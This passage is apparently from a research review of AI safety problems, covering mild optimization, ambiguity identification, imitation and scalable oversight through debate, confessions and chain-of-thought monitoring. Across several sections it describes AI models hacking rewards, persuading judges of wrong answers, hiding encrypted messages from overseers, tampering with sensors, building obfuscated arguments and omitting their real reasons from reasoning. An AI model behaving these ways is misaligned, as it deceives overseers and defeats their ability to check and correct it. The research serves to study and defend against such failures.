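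*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents. It replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and used a weight that rises after each observed violation. This method helps with harms that people can tolerate seeing more than once.

### Why "good enough" is not mild

Nick Bostrom suggested that agents could *satisfice*, meaning they accept any plan above some threshold. Taylor and colleagues describe an agent that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a probability of 99.9%. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. The threshold only rules out plans that achieve too little, so this plan passes, as Bostrom acknowledged.

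Limiting the target doesn't help either, because an agent that must make exactly 1,000 paperclips can still use unlimited resources to check its count and its sensors.

Jessica Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, chooses partly at random. It uses a *base distribution* γ, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones that together have probability q under γ. It then picks one of these with probability proportional to γ. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

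This limits the harm from costs that nobody has specified. Let c(a) be the unknown cost of action a, which is never negative, and let π(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions outside the top group have probability zero, and those inside have γ(a)/q, so π(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Therefore

Σₐ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ γ(a) · c(a)

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the trusted behaviour in the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. A maximizer has no such limit, because the highest-scoring action may be disastrous and it would take that action every time. Taylor and colleagues add that quantilizing is the best strategy under the worst-case cost function whose average under the base distribution is still low.

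How useful the limit is depends on the base distribution, which Taylor and colleagues saw as the main problem. Random motor commands may be fairly safe, but hardly any sequence of them would build a house, so even the top 1% of sequences would be useless. If one sequence in a billion worked, q would have to be about one in a billion, and the limit would allow a billionfold increase in expected harm. The limit also weakens when an agent quantilizes each step separately. Over ten steps with q = 0.01, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of up to 100¹⁰. Human behaviour is a more useful base, but the agent would need to be able to imitate it reliably.

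### Staying close to a starting model

Developers of language models use a related idea. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

average reward − β · Σₐ π(a) · ln(π(a)/γ(a))

Here γ is the starting model, π is the trained model and a is a response. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, so it favours good responses more smoothly than a quantilizer does. The base distribution is the starting model, which learned from human text.

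A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence from the starting model of at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Another policy with the same divergence can be much more dangerous, because the penalty limits an average over responses and not how much more likely each response can become. If the starting model gives a harmful response once in a million times, the quantilizer gives it at most 0.01% of the time, but another policy with a divergence of 4.6 could give it 38% of the time.

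In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of optimizing an imperfect reward. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller models to predict its scores, and optimized responses against the smaller models. As the responses moved further from the starting model, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping early.

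They found the same pattern when they generated n responses and kept the one with the highest score. This can make any response at most n times as likely, so with n = 100 it has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. That limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the selected responses are good.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in 2024 that the penalty can fail for a more basic reason. Suppose the starting model is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person. Its predictions are uncertain in a situation unlike any in its data, so it gives some probability to many simple behaviours that the person would never choose. If one of them has a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that adopts it incurs a penalty of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Once the behaviour has begun, the imitator gives a high probability to more of the same, so continuing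 adds little to the penalty. A capable agent could also create the unfamiliar situation itself. Cohen and colleagues considered current systems too weak to show exactly this failure, though they found some evidence of its relevance when they fine-tuned a language model.

A KL penalty can also fail if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward under the penalty without being any more useful than the starting model. They warned that future sources of reward might have errors of this kind, though the reward models they measured did not seem to.

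Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a stricter penalty, the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratio π/γ instead of its logarithm. They applied it to how often the agent reaches each situation, since small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In the harmful-response example, a policy with the same chi-squared divergence as the quantilizer could give that response at most about 1% of the time. The penalty comes closer to the quantilizer's guarantee, but it still relies on a safe starting policy.

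### Verdict

The problem of domesticity and impact measures is *partly answered*. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation avoid several bad incentives in small worlds, but neither reliably separates intended effects from side effects. The problem has been *absorbed into machine learning* as the study of side effects in reinforcement learning. Overman and Bayati still used the penalty in 2026, but as part of an oversight method and not as a new measure of impact.

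Mild optimization is also *partly answered*. Quantilizers limit the expected harm from a wrong goal only if a safe and useful base distribution is already available, and nobody knows how to provide one for tasks beyond what people can do. This problem too has been *absorbed into machine learning*, where researchers limit how far a trained model moves from its starting point rather than how hard it searches.

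## Recognizing ambiguous and atypical cases

A trusted starting model gives the least protection in situations unlike its training data. A system that recognized such situations could ask a person what to do or avoid acting on them. In the 2014 box on ambiguity identification, Soares and Fallenstein asked how to use a training set and a world-model to identify the dimensions that the training set neglects. Taylor and colleagues returned to this question in 2016 as inductive ambiguity identification, which concerns when a system should query a person. They also asked how a classifier can learn useful concepts that exclude highly atypical examples, so that a system acts only on examples that are ordinary enough. They called this the problem of conservative concepts.

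Suppose a training set labels happy humans "good" and suffering humans "bad". Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that the simplest generalization may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, in which case the system might build cheerful animatronic figures. They wanted the system to generate queries that resemble the training data but differ in a way the data doesn't cover, such as a picture of a smiling machine. It would also need to distinguish differences people care about, such as whether the figures are human, from those they don't, such as whether there is a breeze.

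### "Knows what it knows" learning

Taylor and colleagues illustrated the problem with a parable. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. Researchers then notice that all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

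In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which a learner detects gaps in its own knowledge.

1. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. Here two survive, "Soviet tanks" and "bright pictures".
2. A Soviet tank on a sunny day satisfies both hypotheses, so the learner classifies it.
3. An American tank on a sunny day satisfies only one. The learner outputs a symbol meaning "ambiguous", and a person supplies the label.
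4. The label "American" eliminates the brightness hypothesis.

MIRI's slides for a 2016 talk describe this as a game. The learner loses if any answer is more than a small amount ε from the truth, and it must not declare too many cases ambiguous. If labels are free of noise and the learner starts with N hypotheses, it never gives a wrong answer and needs at most N − 1 queries, because each query eliminates at least one hypothesis. This guarantee holds even if new cases don't resemble old ones, for example if the Soviets start disguising their tanks.

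In 2016, efficient methods for KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite sets or linear rules with few variables. The guarantee also depends on realizability, which means that the set must contain the true hypothesis.

These assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because a larger set of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one but also creates more disagreement. If the set included every possible way of labelling pictures, some surviving hypotheses would label each new picture Soviet and others would label it American, so the learner would ask about all of them. István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári weakened the realizability assumption in 2011, but Taylor and colleagues noted that the number of labels needed could then grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules. If it doubled with each variable,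 30 variables would require about a billion labels.

MIRI's slides also suggest a Bayesian version, in which the learner's prior gives every labelling rule at least 1/k of the probability that the true prior gives it. The learner's real risk is then at most k times its own estimate, though someone still has to justify the value of k. With k = 1,000, a learner that keeps its estimated risk of any serious error below one in a million has a real risk below one in a thousand.

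### The problem in trained networks

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed that the tank problem, which they called *underspecification*, is common in modern machine learning. The same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on test data similar to the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data, even if the models differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

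An agent shows *goal misgeneralization* when it keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In a 2022 example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had no procedure to query its trainers about which goal they meant.

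Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn's DivDis method, also from 2022, comes close to what MIRI sought in its 2014 agenda. It trains several classifiers that must all fit the labelled data but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled data of a new kind. A person then labels a few of the disputed examples to select one classifier. In the parable, one classifier might track the tank and another the brightness, and a single label would be enough to choose between them. But the method needs unlabelled pictures in which brightness doesn't match tank type the way it did in the labelled ones. If the new pictures have the same gap as the old, the method can't reveal it.

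*Out-of-distribution detection* is the task of flagging inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no algorithm can learn to do this reliably in some broad settings, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but also found conditions under which it is possible. Novelty is also an imperfect sign of ambiguity. A tank in deep snow may look new and still be easy to classify, while a sunny picture of an American tank can be ambiguous even though both features are familiar.

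*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The set contains the true label at about the rate the user chooses, such as 95%, so an ambiguous case will usually get more than one label. The guarantee requires that the data could equally well have arrived in any order, which isn't true if an opponent adapts. Taylor and colleagues also objected that a 5% error rate is far too high when a single mistake could be disastrous. The rate is also an average, so if 950 of 1,000 pictures are easy and 50 are hard, a method can be right 95% of the time and wrong about every hard picture.

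### Agents that assume the worst

An agent that can do irreversible harm can't safely resolve ambiguity by experiment. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no evidence about which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. In several theories, the agent can therefore consult a *mentor*, a person or a policy that people already trust.

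*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that assigns a Bayesian probability to each of its world-models. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It sometimes lets a mentor act instead, more often when the mentor might earn much more reward.

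This agent can avoid a disaster that nobody has described to it. Let E be some event that has never happened, and let μ be the true world. If the agent's class of models is broad enough, it also contains a model μ_E that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence can separate the two models before E happens, so μ_E always keeps a fixed share of μ's probability. If β is high enough, μ_E stays on the list. The agent then expects nothing from causing E, so it does something else or calls the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

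1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. If this is one in 100,000, the agent needs β = 99.99999% for a 99% guarantee.

Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. The proofs give no bound on how long this takes, and they assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses. The calculations are intractable except for very simple classes of models. The argument also applies to good events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first explosion of some kind may, for the same reason, leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor.

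*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applied similar reasoning to a guardrail that approves or rejects an agent's actions. It compared the guardrail to a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory of the world. The average of the members' estimates of harm could be lower than the correct estimate, but the highest can't be.

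To exclude implausible theories, the guardrail ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never removed. The highest estimate of harm among the remaining theories is then always at least the true probability of harm.

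Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, whose payoffs depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values. The machine exploded if a payoff was too high. All 1,024 combinations of hidden values were equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls, guardrails with α near zero rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also lost most of the reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging the theories' estimates. Small risks also add up over an episode. If each pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 93%.

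The approach has an advantage when a system might tamper with its sensors. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the sensor has recorded harm" make identical predictions while the sensor works, so data collected during that time can't show which is right. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both theories, and can reject the first act of tampering if the "harm has occurred" theory counts tampering as harm.

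### Asking for help without Bayesian beliefs

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replaced the prior over world-models with the assumption that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is probably safe in a similar one, and that this becomes less likely as the situations differ more. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same decision.

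Under this assumption alone, an agent in the worst case either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions, both the rate at which the agent asks for help and the total extra risk of catastrophe approach zero as the number of steps grows.

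Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward in a world where their actions have lasting effects. Their agent follows its own learned policy only if it has seen the mentor take the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks. Over T steps, with situations described by n numbers, the number of queries grows in proportion to

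T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The table shows what this gives for a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

| Numbers describing a situation | Queries in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 530,000 |
| 100 | 930,000 |

A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so an agent working directly from images would ask at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could reduce it considerably. They also assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. The theorem therefore shows how useful recognizing unfamiliar cases would be, but it assumes the ability that MIRI's researchers wanted to create.

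### Ordinary screwdrivers

Taylor and colleagues explained conservative concepts with the example of a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and has to make screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The narrowest possible rule accepts only the original 10,000 screwdrivers, so the system would report that it can't make any more. People want a rule between these extremes that leads the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

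A system trying to maximize a classifier's confidence searches for the classifier's mistakes. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy showed in 2014 that these mistakes are easy to find. They changed a picture of a panda in a way a person would not notice, and a neural network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such pictures are called *adversarial examples*. Developers can add them to the training data with correct labels, but Taylor and colleagues noted that the retrained networks still misclassified other adversarial examples, and that people may find it hard to label very strange cases.

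Another approach trains one network to make objects and a second to distinguish them from real examples. This can fail because detecting a difference is often easier than removing it. If the first network doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers, the second can reject every screwdriver the first one makes.

Taylor and colleagues also suggested defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive examples. A KWIK learner could then make only objects that all its surviving hypotheses classify as screwdrivers. This rules out objects that the hypotheses classify differently, but not necessarily strange ones. If none of the hypotheses depend on size, they will all classify a two-metre screwdriver as a screwdriver. A quantilizer instead limits strange choices by staying close to trusted behaviour.

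Developers of language models face a similar problem when they optimize responses against a learned reward model. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that training several reward models and using the lowest score greatly reduced the resulting errors. This is a practical form of pessimism, because a strange response scores well only if every model overrates it. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the models can share errors. As with KWIK learning, agreement is reassuring only if at least one of the hypotheses is right.

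### Whether language models admit uncertainty

Language models can ask for clarification in ordinary words, but they often answer without asking. *AbstentionBench* (Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with missing information, false premises or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. Better instructions helped but did not solve the problem. The tested models predate the leading ones of late 2026, so current rates may differ.

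Adam Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025. Many benchmarks give a model no credit for answering "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.8 points and abstaining would be better. Developers can change such incentives much more easily than they can make a network's hypotheses include the truth.

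But a benchmark can include only ambiguities that its designers have noticed. A model that asks about all of them might still miss one that nobody thought to check, like the weather in the tank pictures.

### Verdict

Ambiguity identification is *partly answered* in both its 2014 and 2016 forms. KWIK learners and pessimistic agents can recognize when they need help, but only if the truth is among hypotheses simple enough to work with. The asking-for-help theorems don't need a prior over world-models because they assume a reliable measure of similarity. The problem has been *absorbed into machine learning*, where it is mainly studied as out-of-distribution detection and abstention.

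The problem of conservative concepts is *open*. A classifier can exclude examples on which hypotheses disagree, but nobody has shown how to train one to exclude all strange examples and still accept useful new cases. It too has been *absorbed into machine learning*, where researchers study adversarial examples and errors in learned rewards.

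## Imitating people and overseeing capable systems

A system that asks a person for help in unfamiliar cases still acts on its own in familiar ones. Taylor and colleagues considered going further and giving the system only one objective, to do what a trusted person would have done given time to think. They drew on essays by Paul Christiano, who argued that a system correctly optimizing this objective would do at least as well as the trusted person would with the same capabilities.

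Two of the 2016 problems come from this idea. Robust human imitation is the problem of training a system to act as a person would on difficult tasks. Informed oversight is the problem of training a system on a person's judgments in a way that helps the person judge it accurately. Training on judgments can make a system more capable than imitation can, because people can often recognize good work that they couldn't have produced.

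### What the imitation problem asks

Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that answers questions in ordinary language. It has a large collection of past questions with one person's answers, and must answer each new question as that person would. They asked how to train it with some statistical guarantee that it eventually gives good answers robustly.

They also wanted a measurable score that would rise as the imitation improved, without rewarding harmful shortcuts. For example, a system that had to find out what someone would have done might operate on the person's brain. One option was to reward the imitator for fooling a second system, as in the screwdriver example. But if the second system understood grammar and not content, the imitator would learn only to write grammatical answers.

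Taylor and colleagues weren't sure imitation could work for a task like designing a new type of jet engine. To imitate a human engineer, the system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering. MIRI thought strict imitation "probably isn't efficiently implementable".

### Imitation without a guarantee

Developers now train language models to imitate human text at very large scale. During pretraining, a model's score for each token is the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If a person would answer "yes" 70% of the time, a model that predicts 70% scores −0.61 on average, while one that predicts 90% scores −0.76. No prediction scores higher on average than the true frequency, so for text this is the kind of score Taylor and colleagues wanted.

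It doesn't provide the guarantee. A good average score on ordinary text is weak evidence of how a system will handle unusual questions, and the text comes from a huge number of writers instead of one trusted person. Small errors can also build up when a system's actions determine what it faces next, because one mistake can lead to situations the training data doesn't cover. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that an imitator's total error over T steps can grow in proportion to T². If it errs once in 1,000 actions in situations the person would normally reach, their bound allows 10 errors over 100 steps, instead of the 0.1 expected if errors didn't build up.

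### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved a guarantee for an imitator whose environment never resets. Earlier theory covered only repeated episodes, in which a driving system, for example, would start again with a new car after every crash.

The imitator has a prior over models of the person it copies, the demonstrator, and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts. It keeps the most probable models, using the same rule and threshold α as the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested. Its probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of these models assigns. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator hands the choice to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

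Suppose two models remain. One gives the first of two actions a probability of 70% and the second 30%, and the other gives each action 50%. The imitator takes the first action with probability 50% and the second with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time. As long as the correct model is on the list, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the demonstrator would be to take it.

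As with the guardrail, a small enough α makes it very likely that the correct model stays on the list forever. As long as it does, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's and the probability of asking approaches zero. Events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely.

Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three in eight steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

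What they could prove is far weaker than this performance. The expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most

A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of possible actions and w is the prior probability of the correct model. With two actions, a w of one in 1,000 and an α that keeps the correct model on the list with 99% probability, this comes to about 5 × 10¹⁹. The theorem would therefore allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than anyone could run it. With the same values, the theorem on unlikely events keeps the imitator's probability of a disaster below 1% only if the demonstrator's own probability has millions of zeros after the decimal point.

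Cohen and colleagues suggest that the imitator could start by watching the demonstrator for a while, which would usually make w much larger. They assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among the models, which they consider unrealistic in many settings, and that designers can estimate w well enough to choose α.

Current language models have also moved away from pure imitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable released model, says that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. When the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, a model can learn methods that no person demonstrated. This can take it beyond human ability, but it also removes the reason to expect it to do nothing worse than the people it learned from. Penalties for moving away from the starting model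 limit this change but don't prevent it, so people have to judge the results.

### Why a cleverer overseer is not enough

Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which take the actions that a person would rate most highly after thinking about them. Taylor and colleagues gave an example of how this can fail even when the person is much more intelligent than the agent. A system that learns to write novels from a collection of human ones could copy an existing novel and rewrite it just enough to defeat a text search. Someone who put the two books side by side would easily see the copying, but the overseer doesn't know which book to look for.

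In another example, a system that draws pictures of cats may hide an encrypted message in the parts of a picture that would otherwise be random. No overseer, however intelligent, has an effective way to tell the message from noise without the recipient's private key.

Christiano suggested that the system output both an action and a report that helps the overseer evaluate the action. For a novel, the report could list the works the story copies or refers to. The report should be as informative as possible, even if it lowers the action's score, as an admission of plagiarism would. Taylor and colleagues didn't know what form such reports should take in general. A list of books can reveal plagiarism but not a hidden message, and a report designed to reveal either one wouldn't cover an offence that nobody has thought of. They also left open how to train a system to produce both a good action and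 an informative report.

MIRI related this problem to *scalable oversight*, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes as the problem of making the most of limited human feedback. Taylor and colleagues were more concerned about systems that are complex and possibly deceptive, even when feedback is plentiful. Researchers now often use "scalable oversight" for both problems.

### Training systems to help the overseer

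In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling*. People train a system on tasks they can judge unaided, then use it to help them judge harder tasks, and repeat. To help people judge a novel, for example, one system might summarize the plot while another looks for copied passages.

OpenAI researchers have tested parts of this approach. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarize sections of a book and then to summarize the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. The model's summaries were as good as human ones for about 5% of books. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticize summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. An AI helper's faults can also affect the systems it helps to train. If it misses copied passages, for example, those systems can learn to copy.

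Collin Burns and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied *weak-to-strong generalization* in 2023. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels and measured how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would achieve with correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 70% closes half the gap. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model and encouraged it to stay confident when it disagreed with the labels. On language tasks, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. Without that encouragement, models trained on weak labels to predict which chatbot responses people prefer closed only about a tenth of the gap.

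The strong model can do better than its labels because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs. This is less reassuring for tasks where no human text contains the answers. The strong model could also learn to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes, a danger that work on eliciting latent knowledge tries to avoid.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how oversight gets worse as the system being overseen becomes more capable than its overseer. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch a system that is trying to mislead it, and rated the players with Elo points, as in chess. They then calculated the chance of success for a chain in which each model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. When the last model in the chain was 400 points stronger than the first, the chance was 52% in debate, 14% in the party game Mafia, 10% in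 finding flaws planted in code and 9% in a war game. The estimates depend on these games, but they suggest that the choice of oversight method matters a great deal.

### Debate and its proofs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and each gets a reward for convincing a human judge. In the plagiarism example, the second system could search the same collection of novels and earn its reward by naming the copied book, so the judge would only have to compare two books.

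Irving and colleagues tested this with a simple image classifier as the judge, which saw only six pixels of each handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. They also proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

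The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) gives this some support, since models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. But arguing for the other side could lead them to produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments.

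In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could win with an *obfuscated argument*. Suppose the debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one of those ten claims is false. But no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time, so the honest debater can't show which claim is wrong.

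Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras got around this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. Their debaters need only realistic computing power, but they would have to explain every part of a large program to defend it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters examine only part of the argument again.

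1. A prover divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. An estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in the same way, and the process continues until a person can judge what is left.

The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover identified the direction of the error. In the huge-number example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it will probably pick a range without one, and the estimate for that range is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten smaller ranges in the next round, the error falls to one point at most. The estimator can therefore keep the prover from benefiting without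 finding the flaw.

An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if errors with probability ε in each subclaim change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the published studies support a drug and each study has a 1% chance of error, the errors overturn the majority with probability at most 4%, so ρ is 4. If ten subclaims must all be true, the same error rate can overturn the conclusion with probability 10%, so ρ is 10. If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it still protects against false ones.

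This protection requires a lot of computation. For an argument with d levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and there are five levels. The estimator's errors have to be smaller than that, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the precision, in this case by a factor of about 17 million. The computation also grows as 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. The protocol therefore saves work only for arguments with few subclaims at each step and a ρ much smaller than q.

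An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) objected that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. They replaced the second system with spot checks. A single untrusted system lists the human judgments that its conclusion depends on and proves that it combined them correctly. This works if a small fraction of wrong judgments can't change the conclusion. If a false conclusion requires more than 10% of the judgments to be wrong, the chance that 50 random checks find no wrong judgment is at most 0.5%.

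Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made such proofs more efficient by returning the system to a saved state before each question, so that its answers can't depend on earlier questions. In a test with a digit classifier as the judge, the checker consulted the judge about 76 times, even for a computation that would otherwise have needed 67 million. The proof fails if the system can store information somewhere that the reset doesn't erase. It also requires someone to specify the task as an exact computation, and nobody knows how to do that for something like judging a novel.

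### Debate in practice

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates about reading-comprehension questions did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results in 2024 when only the debaters could see the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% without help.

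*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems and found that it helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points to a further problem for developers who want AI judges to replace people in training.

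In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model to solve mathematical problems and criticize solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers instead reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

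The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability is valuable because people who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training. The stability depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Debate thus gave the model a new way to exploit the judge, and the researchers had to find and block it themselves. The word limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

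### Confessions

OpenAI's confession training comes closest to the report that Christiano suggested. In 2025 Joglekar and colleagues trained models to add a confession after their main answer, and rewarded its honesty regardless of how well the models had done the task. A model that admitted its novel was plagiarised would keep the reward the novel had earned. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour.

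Separate rewards remove the conflict between a good score and an informative report. Someone still has to check the report, though, and a judge who can't detect plagiarism can't tell an honest denial from a false one. The method therefore depends on honesty carrying over from cases that people can check to cases that they can't. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this in 2025, when models that had learned to admit simple factual mistakes also admitted to hidden objectives.

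Confession training changes the same parameters that produce the main answer, so it could affect the model's other behaviour. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest reporter in an additional set of parameters that is switched off while the main model works.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. An overseer can read it as a kind of report, and it may mention a copied book even if the final answer doesn't. A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. But if developers reward reasoning for looking innocent, a model may learn to leave out its real reasons.

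On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given Astra a range of tasks and asked a second model what Astra had done, for example whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model saw Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. OpenAI scored it on how many real cases it caught and how many false ones it correctly ruled out.

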